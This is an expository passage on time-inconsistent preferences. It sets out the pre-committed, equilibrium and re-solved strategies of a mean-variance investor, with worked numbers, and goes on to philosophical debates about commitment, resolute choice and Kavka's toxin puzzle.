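The median investor has many equilibria even with a finite horizon, one for each value of ξ. Suppose stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, which pays no interest, and have a volatility of 20 per cent. The Kelly fraction is then 1. With a starting wealth of 100 and a horizon of ten years, the formula of He and colleagues gives these medians:

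| Guaranteed minimum ξ | Initial amount in stocks | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 104.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 111.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 122.1 |

At every date, a lower ξ gives a higher median, so all the selves would agree to lower it. If the investor can borrow without limit, ξ can be negative and has no best value. He and colleagues suggest setting ξ according to the largest loss the investor can tolerate, so an investor willing to lose at most 20 per cent would choose 80. This is sensible, but it relies on a dislike of losses that was not part of the original objective, the median.

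### When an equilibrium exists

A small change in the same investor's objective can leave no equilibrium or only a trivial one. Among the linear strategies that He and colleagues consider, an investor who maximises the 60th percentile of final wealth has no equilibrium, and one who maximises the 40th percentile has only the equilibrium of never holding stocks. Close to the final date, average returns have little time to build up, and the spread of outcomes matters much more. Taking more risk then always raises the 60th percentile and lowers the 40th, so the first investor wants unlimited risk and the second wants none.

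Björk, Khapko and Murgoci listed a general proof of existence as a hard open problem in 2016. By 2021, according to He and Zhou, there were a few existence theorems, but all assumed that the agent cannot control volatility. Under this assumption, an agent may influence how its wealth drifts, for example by consuming less, but not the size of the random shocks. Most of these theorems also depended on finding smooth solutions to the equations.

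Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, prove that equilibria exist in a broad class of infinite-horizon problems without requiring smooth solutions. They first add a small reward for acting unpredictably. Each self then randomises over all possible actions, favouring better ones, and its behaviour changes gradually with the circumstances. This avoids the kind of discontinuity that can destroy equilibria in discrete time, and they use a fixed-point theorem to show that the modified problem has an equilibrium. They then prove that, as the reward shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the original problem, in which a self may choose at random between actions. The result also supports learning algorithms that use a small amount of random exploration to find equilibria. The theorem requires bounded payoffs and random shocks that never die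 out, and it still assumes that the agent cannot control volatility.

*A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) constructs equilibria for an infinite horizon under an added condition, and leaves open the case where the shocks can vanish. For preferences that depend on the current state, most earlier results showed only that a smooth solution, if someone could find one, would be an equilibrium. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo give equations that characterise the equilibrium without requiring smoothness, again assuming the agent cannot control volatility. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) treats agents who can make sudden lump-sum changes as well as gradual ones.

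None of these existence theorems covers an investor who decides how much stock to hold, because that decision changes the volatility of wealth. Economists have to find such an investor's equilibrium explicitly and then check it, as they have done for the mean-variance objective.

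## The mean-variance investor: both strategies worked out

Economists can write down both strategies exactly for an investor with the mean-variance objective. They found the pre-committed strategy first. Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, then derived the equilibrium strategy by dynamic programming. At each date, the investor wants to maximise

E[X] − (γ/2) Var[X],

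where X is final wealth, γ measures risk aversion, and both the expectation and the variance depend on what the investor knows at that date.

### Why the selves disagree

Let Y be the news that arrives between date 0 and date 1. The variance of final wealth, seen from date 0, has two parts:

Var[X] = E[Var(X | Y)] + Var(E[X | Y]).

The first part is the average variance that remains after the news. The second comes from the gap between expected wealth after good news and after bad news, which matters to self 0 but no longer to self 1.

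He and Zhou give an example in which an agent chooses between two gambles after a coin toss. After heads, the choice is between an even chance of $0 or $200 and an even chance of $50 or $150. After tails, it is between an even chance of $0 or $200 and an even chance of $1,050 or $1,150. Self 1 takes the larger gamble after tails because it has a higher mean and a lower variance. Self 0 wants it to take the smaller one, because the larger gamble makes expected wealth $100 after heads and $1,100 after tails, and this gap alone adds 250,000 to self 0's variance. He and Zhou's agent cares only about variance, but the conflict remains if the agent also values the mean and has, say, γ = 0.01. By self 0's objective, the best plan with the larger gamble then scores −662.5, and the best plan with the smaller one scores 68.75.

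So self 0 wants self 1 to give up at least $850, whatever happens, to make the outcomes after heads and tails more alike. Variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones, so it is not obvious that self 0's wishes make more sense than self 1's.

### Deriving the two strategies

Suppose the investor can hold a safe asset that pays no interest and a stock with volatility σ and Sharpe ratio ρ. The Sharpe ratio is the expected return above the safe rate divided by the volatility, so the stock's expected return is ρσ a year. The investor trades continuously and can borrow without limit. If it holds a sum u in the stock for a short time dt, its wealth grows by uρσ dt on average, with variance u²σ² dt.

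The pre-committed strategy is hard to find directly because the variance contains the square of an expectation, (E[X])². The usual solution is to replace this square with something linear. For any number m, (E[X])² is at least 2mE[X] − m², and the two are equal when m = E[X]. Let m be the expected final wealth under the best plan, and put 2mE[X] − m² in place of the square. This leaves the best plan's score unchanged and cannot raise any other plan's score, so the best plan is still the best. *The mean-variance portfolio selection based on the average and current profitability* (2024) uses the same step, known as embedding. After completing the square, the new problem is to minimise

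E[(k − X)²], where k = m + 1/γ.

The investor therefore behaves as if it had a target k for its final wealth, a little above the wealth it expects to reach.

Let z = k − x be the distance between current wealth x and the target k. Holding u in stock for a time dt changes the expected value of z² by (u²σ² − 2zuρσ) dt, which is lowest at u = ρz/σ. This choice is also optimal over the whole horizon, because later trading multiplies the remaining z² by a factor that depends only on the time left.

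It remains to find k. Under this rule the expected distance to the target shrinks at a rate of ρ² a year, so after T years it is e^(−ρ²T) times the initial distance. But the expected final distance is k − m, which equals 1/γ. The initial distance must then be e^(ρ²T)/γ, and with initial wealth x₀ the pre-committed investor holds

(ρ/σ)(x₀ + e^(ρ²T)/γ − x)

in stock.

The equilibrium takes less work. Suppose that every later self will hold a sum in stock that does not depend on its wealth. A gain or loss now then passes straight into final wealth and has no effect on later gains. The present self, by holding u for a time dt, adds uρσ dt to the mean and u²σ² dt to the variance. It maximises uρσ − (γ/2)u²σ², so it holds

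ρ/(σγ).

This sum doesn't depend on wealth either, and the same reasoning applies at every date, so the assumption about later selves is correct.

### How the two investors behave

Suppose the stock has an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, so ρ = 0.4. The investor starts with 100, invests for ten years and has γ = 0.1. The equilibrium investor always holds 20 in stock. The pre-committed investor has a target of 149.5 and always holds twice the gap between its current wealth and the target in stock, so it starts with 99.1 in stock.

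The next table shows what each would hold after five years, at three levels of wealth. The last column shows what the self at year 5 would hold if it could make a new pre-committed plan.

| Wealth at year 5 | Pre-committed holding | Equilibrium holding | Holding under a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 139.1 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 99.1 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 130 | 39.1 | 20 | 44.5 |

The pre-committed investor buys more stock after losses, borrowing if necessary, and sells as its wealth approaches the target. It never quite reaches the target, because it takes less and less risk as it gets closer.

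How strongly the investor's self at year 5 objects to the old plan depends on how the first five years went. With a wealth of 130, it values continuing with the plan at 136.0 and the best new plan at 136.1, so it has almost no reason to switch. With a wealth of 80, it values continuing at only 58.5 and the best new plan at 86.1. After such heavy losses, the old plan requires borrowing to buy more stock, but the year-5 self would rather sell all its stock and keep the 80. The investor has about a 4 per cent chance of being at 80 or below by then, and in most cases the two selves disagree little.

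### What pre-commitment is worth to self 0

Cash has no variance, so self 0 values holding only cash at x₀. Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, derives the value of each strategy. With zero interest, the gains over holding cash are

- (e^(ρ²T) − 1)/(2γ) for the pre-committed strategy, and
- ρ²T/(2γ) for the equilibrium strategy.

Their ratio depends only on ρ²T. With ρ = 0.4, pre-commitment is worth about 2.5 times as much as the equilibrium when T = 10, but only about 8 per cent more when T = 1. The exponential e^(ρ²T) − 1 equals ρ²T plus terms in (ρ²T)² and higher powers, which are small over a short horizon and dominate over a long one.

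This advantage comes from the second part of the variance formula. The pre-committed investor sells after gains and buys after losses, which narrows the gap between its expected final wealth after good news and after bad news. Selves in an equilibrium have no reason to narrow that gap.

*Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares the two strategies in a market where prices can jump. Under the mean-variance objective, the equilibrium investor again holds less stock than the pre-committed one, though the difference is small at short horizons. But when the paper replaces variance with a measure based on value at risk (the loss an investor exceeds only with a given small probability), the equilibrium investor takes noticeably more risk than the pre-committed one at short horizons.

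### Solving the problem again at every moment

Pedersen and Peskir proposed a third strategy in 2017, and Vigna compares it with the other two. The investor works out the pre-committed plan at every moment, follows it for an instant, and then makes a new one. This is the naive strategy in continuous time, although an investor could also adopt it knowingly. Each new plan starts from current wealth with the time that remains, so the distance to the newest target is always e^(ρ²(T−t))/γ, and the investor holds

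(ρ/(σγ)) e^(ρ²(T−t)).

In the example, the holding starts at 99.1, as under pre-commitment, and falls steadily to 20, whatever happens to wealth. The strategy is not time-consistent under the equilibrium definition, because a self that foresaw how its successors would trade would want to hold less. Vigna nevertheless calls it time-consistent because the same formula applies whatever the starting date and wealth.

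| Strategy | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Value to self 0 | Chance of ending below 100 | Worst 1 per cent end below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-committed | 139.5 | 19.9 | 119.8 | 3% | 64 |
| Equilibrium | 116.0 | 12.6 | 108.0 | 10% | 87 |
| Re-solved | 139.5 | 34.3 | 80.7 | 12% | 60 |

On average, the re-solving (naive) investor holds as much stock at each date as the pre-committed one, so their final wealth has the same mean. But the naive investor does not sell after gains or buy after losses, and the variance is three times as large. Self 0 would rather hold cash than follow this strategy once ρ²T is above ln 3, or about 1.1, which for ρ = 0.4 means a horizon longer than about seven years. This differs from the case of the three-period saver with logarithmic utility, where the naive and equilibrium strategies led to exactly the same spending.

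The pre-committed investor rarely loses money, but its losses can be very large. It ends below 100 in only 3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the equilibrium investor, because it keeps buying until prices recover. If they do not recover in time, it ends up much poorer, and in about 3 cases in 1,000 ends in debt.

Later selves' valuations matter too, so Vigna also measures how satisfied the investor can expect to be at each date t, by taking the value that self t will place on the rest of the strategy and averaging it over everything that could happen before t. By this measure, the equilibrium is better than re-solving up to a break-even date and worse afterwards. With ρ = 0.4, this date comes after 1.99 years for a ten-year horizon and after 15.69 years for a forty-year horizon. An investor choosing between these two strategies must therefore weigh the satisfaction of its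 early selves against that of its later ones.

Vigna also concludes that pre-commitment beats both alternatives at every date before the last. The calculation squares the investor's average distance from the target, but it should average the squared distance, which is larger. With this corrected, pre-commitment still beats the equilibrium at every date, but the re-solved strategy overtakes it after about 3.8 years in the example. Pre-committed investors who have been unlucky still hold a lot of stock late in the horizon, which lowers the average.

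### Should the holding depend on wealth?

Björk, Murgoci and Zhou (2014), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with State-Dependent Risk Aversion*, object that the equilibrium investor puts the same sum in stock whether their wealth is 100 dollars or 100,000,000 dollars. They consider this economically unreasonable and attribute it to the constant γ. In a single-period model, one can answer the objection by choosing a γ that suits the investor's wealth. The same answer works for the pre-committed investor, who judges everything from date 0. In an equilibrium, however, every date counts equally, and a γ that suited the initial wealth may not suit the investor's later wealth.

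They therefore let risk aversion depend on current wealth x, replacing γ with γ/x. They give two reasons. First, the mean is in dollars and the variance in squared dollars, so risk aversion should be in units of one over dollars for the two to be added. Second, the original single-period theory applied the mean-variance objective to rates of return instead of wealth, which is equivalent to using γ/x.

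With this change, the equilibrium investor holds a fraction c(t) of its wealth in stock. With zero interest, c solves the equation

c(t) = (ρ/(σγ)) [exp(−∫(ρσc + σ²c²) ds) + γ exp(−∫σ²c² ds) − γ],

where both integrals run from t to T. The fraction today thus depends on the fractions that later selves will choose. Björk and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and calculate it by starting from a guess and substituting it into the right-hand side repeatedly.

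In their numerical example, the expected stock return is 12 per cent, the interest rate is 4 per cent, volatility is 20 per cent and γ = 3. The investor holds about 20 per cent of its wealth in stock with ten years to go, rising to 67 per cent at the end. In Merton's standard model, an investor with comparable risk aversion holds 67 per cent throughout. The early selves hold less because an early gain leads later selves to hold more stock, which adds to the variance that the early selves have to take into account.

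The complaint is strongest when wealth changes a great deal. For an investor whose wealth moves between 80 and 130, always holding 20 in stock is not absurd. As Vigna notes, the equilibrium strategy is also optimal for an investor who maximises the expected value of −(1/γ)e^(−γX), a utility function economists often use, and that investor's preferences are time-consistent. Using γ/x makes the equilibrium more plausible, but only by changing the investor's preferences. It also adds a second source of time inconsistency, since the investor's attitude to risk now changes whenever their wealth does.

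### Keeping the target fixed

The derivation of the pre-committed strategy also shows how to make it time-consistent. After working out the target k, the investor keeps it fixed and replaces the mean-variance objective with the induced objective, which is to minimise E[(k − X)²] at every later date. This is the expectation of a fixed function of final wealth X, so the investor's later selves will agree with the plan. Holding ρ/σ times the distance to the target remains the best choice at every date and every level of wealth.

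The mean-variance investor's later selves reject the plan because each would calculate a new target. In the example, the year-5 self would lower the target from 149.5 to 102.3 if wealth were 80, and raise it slightly, to 152.3, if wealth were 130. Choosing between the induced objective and the original one therefore means choosing whether to revise the target when wealth changes. He and Jiang study investors who revise it. Their investor minimises variance subject to a minimum expected final wealth. In one version, this minimum is a fixed multiple of current wealth, so it falls after every loss.

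The same method works for other measures of risk. Chen, Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation for Optimal Decumulation*, consider a retiree who wants to withdraw as much as possible over 30 years without running out of money. They measure the risk by expected shortfall, the average final wealth in the worst 5 per cent of cases. This equals the highest value, over all thresholds W, of

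E[W + min(X − W, 0)/0.05].

If each self chose its own W, the retiree's preferences would be time-inconsistent. Chen and colleagues choose W at the start and never change it, so the objective is the expectation of a fixed function. They then train neural networks to choose the withdrawals and investments, and the results closely match their solution of the equations.

*Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) defends this approach on practical grounds. People saving for a pension usually start with a rough idea of the minimum they want to end up with, and a fixed threshold is consistent with that minimum. Forcing time consistency on an objective based on expected shortfall can produce strategies with undesirable properties, even under realistic conditions.

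One can also keep the mean-variance objective and change the later selves' risk aversion until they accept the plan, as *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) shows. In the present example, a self with wealth x at date t would need a risk aversion of

e^(ρ²(T−t))/(k − x).

At year 5, this risk aversion is 0.032 with a wealth of 80 and 0.114 with a wealth of 130, compared with 0.1 at the start. The investor would have to become much bolder after losing money and more cautious after making it. Björk and colleagues assume the opposite, that richer investors are less averse to risk. The 2016 paper also acknowledges the drawback that one must already know the optimal strategy to calculate the risk aversion that would justify it.

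So an investor who really has a target has a good reason, in the induced objective, to follow the pre-committed strategy. But an investor who wants a high mean and a low variance at every date will still want to abandon the plan after heavy losses. Vigna similarly argues that each of the two strategies is optimal for some time-consistent objective, but that neither objective is the mean-variance one the investor started with.

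### Constraints and compromises

If the investor trades only once a year, or if prices jump, its wealth can overshoot the target. The formula then gives a negative holding, which means the investor sells borrowed stock that it expects to rise, in order to lose money and get back to the target. *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014) studies trading at fixed dates with restrictions on what an investor may hold. In its simulations, wealth exceeded this kind of threshold with a probability of 5.7 per cent for normally distributed returns and 5.9 per cent for t-distributed returns. An investor who minds only falling short would avoid the problem by moving to the safe asset on reaching the target. Vigna also cites revised strategies that let the investor withdraw surplus money from the portfolio, and these do better than the original pre-committed strategy.

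The 2014 paper replaces equilibrium with a weaker requirement. The rest of the plan must always remain efficient, meaning that no other plan offers the same mean with less variance. Suitable constraints on the portfolio ensure this. Judged from date 0, the resulting strategies offer a worse combination of mean and variance than full pre-commitment but a much better one than the equilibrium. Most of the equilibrium's disadvantage may therefore come from requiring every self to agree with the exact plan.

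*Handle Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control via Fictitious Game* (Ni, Si and Zhang, 2020) constructs a different compromise. Ni, Si and Zhang add an imaginary player who looks for the best plan from date 0, while the real investor looks for an equilibrium. Both players' objectives include a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between their actions. With no penalty, the investor follows the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and a penalty brings the two players' choices closer together. They apply the method to a mean-variance investor, but the theory doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

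Vigna reports that Bensoussan, Wong and Yam found in 2019 that a constraint can make an equilibrium investor better off, which never happens under pre-commitment. A pre-committed investor controls the whole plan, so losing options cannot help. In an equilibrium, the present self does not control later selves, and it may benefit from a constraint that removes options it did not want them to use.

### If the investor is wrong about the market

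All the values so far assume that the investor knows the stock's true Sharpe ratio. Suppose it plans for a ratio of 0.4 but the true ratio is lower, and it never finds out. The next table gives the value of each strategy to self 0 in the ten-year example, calculated with the true ratio. Cash is worth 100.

| True Sharpe ratio | Pre-committed | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 119.8 | 108.0 |
| 0.3 | 90.6 | 104.0 |
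| 0.2 | 29.4 | 100.0 |

The equilibrium strategy does better if the true ratio is below about 0.34. An investor who is too optimistic loses money more often than it expected, and under the pre-committed plan it buys more stock after each loss. The equilibrium investor makes the same mistake about the stock but never holds more than 20. Expected returns are hard to estimate from past prices, so an error of this size is plausible.

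These figures exaggerate the danger for ordinary investors, since few people can borrow without limit. Forsyth and Vetzal (2017) test the pre-committed strategy under more realistic conditions in *Dynamic Mean Variance Asset Allocation*. They estimate the returns on stocks and bonds from 89 years of data, allow for sudden jumps in stock prices and let the investor rebalance only once a year. A limit on borrowing would prevent the largest purchases after losses, but it would also reduce the gain from pre-commitment, which depends on those purchases.

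Re-solving offers some protection because it keeps adjusting the target, while pre-commitment sticks to the old one. Vigna reports that Menoncin and Vigna compared the two strategies for a pension scheme in 2020 and found that re-solving coped better with extreme market returns, whether good or bad.

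## Which strategy should an agent adopt?

Whether an agent should adopt the pre-committed strategy or an equilibrium strategy depends on which of its selves the plan should serve, and on whether self 0 can really choose a plan that a later self will want to drop.

### The case for pre-commitment

An agent can only choose a strategy using the preferences it has at the time. Self 0's preferences favour the pre-committed strategy by definition, so self 0 should adopt it if it can get the later selves to carry it out. Strotz accepted this argument and thought that when the future is certain, a person whose selves disagree will always prefer to precommit.

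The proviso is the weak point. Self 0 of the three-period saver can hope that later selves will follow the plan, but self 1 will still overspend. Strotz considered it rational for a person to drop the plan he thought best yesterday, and also to try to ensure that tomorrow he does what he wants today. An agent that adopts the pre-committed plan without a way to enforce it is a naive agent, and a naive mean-variance investor with a long horizon would do better to hold cash. Defenders of pre-commitment reply that agents can enforce their plans through means such as locked accounts and promises. Some philosophers add that a rational agent needs only resolve to keep to its plan.

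Self 0 may also be wrong about the future, and a pre-committed agent with a good lock cannot correct the mistake when it finds out. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that a plan fixed at the start gets worse as events drift away from what the agent anticipated, especially over a long horizon. This is only partly right, because a pre-committed strategy already includes an action for every state that the agent could foresee. Lesmana and Pun also note that equilibrium plans are robust to the agent's own shifting preferences, not to risks from outside, and an agent with a false model of the market will use that model to calculate its equilibrium. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep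 their options open. So self 0 should subtract the value of those options from the gain it expects from pre-commitment.

The premise that self 0 should go by its own preferences makes the plan depend on when the agent happened to start planning. If the three-period saver had planned one period earlier, all three periods would have been in the future, β would have cancelled, and the best plan would have been to consume a third of its wealth in each period instead of half of it in period 0. And if self 0 is entitled to bind self 1, then the self before it was entitled to bind self 0, against self 0's preferences.

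Strotz saw this as a problem of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose. Someone who holds the principle has to say which date's choice counts. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers whose eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother takes over with favourites of his own. The eldest can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or be extra generous to his favourites while he still can, but an outsider has no reason to treat his wishes as the family's.

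A defender of pre-commitment can answer that self 0 claims no authority. Self 0 has to do something, has only its own preferences to go by, and need not consult self 1, which will not consult it either. This argument is consistent, but it is advice only to self 0 and gives nobody else a reason to help self 0 bind the later selves.

A better answer is that the later selves often gain too. If the saver has five periods instead of three, with β still 1/2 and δ still 1, the pre-committed plan is to consume 1/3 at once and 1/6 in each of the other four periods, while the equilibrium path is about (0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13, 0.07). Self 1 would like to consume 0.27 instead of 1/6, but in the equilibrium the selves after it also overspend, which it dislikes. On balance it prefers the pre-committed plan by about 0.3 per cent of its wealth, and every other self prefers it by more. With only three or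 four periods, self 1 is worse off under the pre-committed plan, because too few selves come after it for their restraint to make up for its own.

The starting date is not arbitrary for an investor who actually set a target on that date and keeps to it by adopting the induced objective.

### The case for equilibrium

The opposing argument is that, without a commitment device, self 0 can choose only plans that its later selves will follow. A plan that a later self will abandon is no more an option than one the agent can't afford. Strotz likewise described future disobedience as a constraint on top of the budget. The plans that all selves will follow are the equilibrium strategies, so self 0 should adopt the best of those. He and Zhou also call the equilibrium the rational choice for an agent who foresees the conflict and has no useful commitment device.

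Some economists also see equilibrium as fair. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* treats the selves as successive governments and equilibrium as a principle of equity between generations, since no government can impose a plan that its successors would reject. Lesmana and Pun give a more practical reason, which is that a program that acts for a person and learns as it goes should keep its plan open to re-evaluation. An equilibrium plan survives re-evaluation as long as the preferences shift as the program predicted. They also point out that pre-committed plans are hard to calculate, because the embedding step that works for the mean-variance investor does not extend easily to other objectives, and searching through every possible path soon takes too long. This difficulty is a good reason for a programmer to prefer equilibrium strategies, but it has no bearing on which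 plan is better.

The phrase "the best of those" assumes that self 0 can choose among the equilibria. A problem may have many, and successive governments, which cannot coordinate their expectations, may end up in a poor one that none of them can leave on its own. A single person is better placed, because self 0 can choose an equilibrium and its successors will remember the decision. Nobody has to enforce it, since no self wants to depart from an equilibrium that it expects the others to follow. This solves the problem when all selves rank the equilibria the same way, as the selves of an investor who maximises median wealth do. When they rank them differently, self 0 will announce the equilibrium it prefers, and the objection about the starting date applies again.

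### When foresight hurts

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) showed that an agent can do worse by foreseeing what its later selves will do. In the paper's example, a person has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The person has β = 1/2 and does no other discounting, so any film in a later week counts for half its value.

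| Week | Value of going now | What the naive viewer expects from waiting | What the sophisticated viewer expects from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 2.5 (half of 5) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 4 (half of 8) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 6.5 (half of 13) |

The naive viewer always believes it will hold out for the last film. It waits in weeks 1 and 2, then gives in and goes in week 3. The sophisticated viewer works backwards. It knows it would give in during week 3, so waiting in week 2 would only get it the film worth 8, and it would go in week 2 instead. Waiting in week 1 would therefore only get it the film worth 5, so it goes in week 1, to the worst film of the four.

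The viewer's foresight makes no self better off. Even with its present bias, the week-1 self values a film worth 8 two weeks later at 4, more than the 3 it gets by going now. The selves of weeks 2 and 3 would also have preferred the naive viewer's outcome, since it leaves them a film still to see.

This can happen even when the bias is small. Suppose β is 0.95, and over 52 weeks each film is 5 per cent better than the one before, so the last is worth about twelve times as much as the first. The sophisticated viewer sees the first film, because at every step it would rather go now than wait a week for a slightly better film. The naive viewer goes in week 51 and loses less than 5 per cent. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove in general that, when the reward comes at once, even a tiny bias can make a sophisticated agent lose nearly everything at stake, while a naive agent loses very little.

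When the cost comes at once, the result is the reverse. In their companion example, the viewer has to miss one of the same four films to write a report. The naive viewer puts it off every week, always believing that it will write the report next Saturday, and ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated viewer sees that if it does not write the report in week 2, it will put it off to the end, so it writes it then and misses only the film worth 5. (A viewer without present bias would write it in week 1.)

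Foresight can even lead an agent to accept an avoidable loss. Suppose the agent must do a task once, and can do it in week 1 for no reward and a later loss of 1, in week 2 for an immediate reward of 5 and a later loss of 8, or in week 3 for a reward of 1 and no loss. Week 3 is better than week 1. But with β = 1/2, the week-2 self would do the task rather than wait, so the week-1 self does it first and accepts the loss of 1.

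Small changes to the problem can reverse the result. If the films are worth 6, 11 and 21, a sophisticated viewer with one coupon again goes in week 1. With two coupons and a limit of one film a week, it sees the two best films, because skipping week 1 commits it to going in both remaining weeks. The naive viewer sees the two worst. O'Donoghue and Rabin also suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour would slow the unravelling, as it does in repeated games between two players, though the unravelling could still begin well before the end.

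The sophisticated viewer in the first example was right to go in week 1, because it knew that it would go in week 2 if it waited, and it could not choose to forget this. So the example does not undermine the argument for equilibrium as advice to an agent that foresees its later choices and has no commitment device. It does refute the idea that equilibrium strategies are in general better than naive ones. It also shows how much a commitment device can be worth, since the week-1 self would value a guarantee of seeing the last film at 6.5, compared with the 3 it gets by going in week 1.

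### A savings plan that every self prefers

Like the generations in Phelps and Pollak's model, the selves of the three-period saver would all prefer another plan, such as (0.49, 0.33, 0.18), to their equilibrium path of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

All three selves prefer this plan to the equilibrium. Self 0 consumes a little less but likes the more even division between its successors, for a net gain equivalent to 0.7 per cent of its wealth. Self 1 also consumes slightly less but leaves more for self 2, for a net gain equivalent to 1.9 per cent. Self 2 gets more.

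Yet it will not happen without some form of commitment. When self 1 inherits 0.51, it would rather consume 0.34 and leave 0.17 than keep to 0.33 and 0.18, even though the gain is worth less than a tenth of one per cent of its wealth. Self 0 can foresee this. It would be very slightly worse off than in the equilibrium if self 1 took 0.34, so it goes back to consuming 1/2.

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes a similar trap for somebody who must save small amounts on many paydays to have a comfortable retirement. The present self's contribution is unnecessary if enough of the other selves save, and wasted if they don't. Each self would therefore rather spend the money, although all of them would rather that everybody saved than that nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which all the players are one person. Andreou argues that even present-biased selves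 may well want their near successors to make sacrifices for the distant ones, if a near successor would give up only small luxuries and the distant one would otherwise lack necessities.

If an agent should adopt the best plan it will actually follow, it may have to accept a result that none of its selves wants. Supporters of equilibrium strategies can accept this, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two prisoners are in separate cells and cannot make a joint decision, and it is less clear that a single person is in the same position.

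### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who will not want to stop after trying it. A naive agent tries the drug and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended a third kind of agent, the resolute one, who would try the drug and then stop because that was the plan.

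Hammond and McClennen disagree about whether an earlier plan gives an agent a reason to follow it. For Hammond, the rational choice at any point depends only on the outcomes that are still open, so an earlier plan matters only if it has changed those outcomes. For McClennen, an agent can have reason to do its part in a plan because it adopted the plan, and agents who reason this way do better. The sophisticated saver would pay up to 2.9 per cent of its wealth for a lock, whereas a resolute saver would follow the same plan without paying anything. Andreou concludes that binding oneself may be "a needlessly roundabout route". If rational agents can resolve to do something and then do it, only agents who irrationally lack resolve need commitment devices.

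In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, McClennen originally presented resolute choice as the solution to one specific problem, which arises for agents who evaluate prospects in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory. The mean-variance investor is such an agent, but the present-biased saver is not. The saver's selves disagree only because time passes, so a further argument is needed to show that it too should be resolute.

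In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to be paid, and the money will be in your account hours before you would drink it. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and because you know this tonight, you may be unable to form the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out the debate about the puzzle.

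McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think you should form the intention and then drink. In their view, rationality requires an agent to follow the way of deliberating that serves it best, not to choose the best action at every moment, and people who keep to plans that were worth adopting will get the million.

The savings plan (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) has the same structure as the toxin puzzle. Self 0 will leave self 1 the extra 0.01 only if it expects self 1 to pass on 0.18. By the time self 1 decides, it already has the extra money and gains nothing more by keeping to the plan. Gauthier's reasoning implies that it should still do so, because it belongs to an agent who was able to save more by being reliable. The sacrifice is also tiny compared with the benefit, as it is when someone drinks the toxin.

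But this reasoning does not extend to the pre-committed plan (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Under that plan, self 1 inherits 1/2, as it does in the equilibrium, but must divide the money in a way it dislikes and gets nothing in return. Whether the agent "did well to adopt" the plan depends on whether we judge it by self 0's preferences or self 1's. The toxin argument therefore supports keeping to plans that benefit all the selves, and it supports the pre-committed plan only when that plan benefits them all, as in the case of the saver with five periods.

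Many philosophers reject the argument even for the toxin, because they find it absurd to make oneself ill for nothing. Derek Parfit gives an example that shows where the argument may go wrong. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but it does not follow that what he does under its influence is rational too. Similarly, a person may benefit from being the sort who drinks the toxin, even if drinking it is not rational.

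Michael Bratman's account gives plans a more modest role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, since people could achieve little without planning. He also holds that if giving in now would leave the agent with regret once the plan is complete, then other things being equal, the agent should not give in, even though it would now prefer to. This condition distinguishes temptation from the toxin case, because a person who spends every retirement contribution will regret it, while a person who has the million and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret. In later work Bratman moved away from the idea that rational agents act against their current preferences, and suggested that the rational pressure may instead be to change those preferences.

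It is hard to decide which regrets count. In the savings example, self 2 will regret that self 1 consumed 1/3 instead of 1/4. But if self 2 cares only about the present, it will regret everything its predecessors consumed, including the amounts in the plan. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, but we can't separate misguided regrets from sound ones without saying how much each period should count, which was the question at issue.

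Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is so important. Somebody who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web only needs to stop early enough to finish the memo, not at a time fixed in advance, because one more second never matters. This seems right for goals to which no single act makes a difference. It does not help self 1 of the three-period saver, who makes one large decision and cannot postpone the restraint.

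### Whose preferences should count?

Economists have used three standards to judge a plan on behalf of the whole person, and not just self 0: the preferences of self 0, the agent's long-run preferences, and unanimity among the selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin define the long-run preferences as those of an imaginary earlier self who has no decision to make and weighs all later periods equally, which amounts to setting β to 1.

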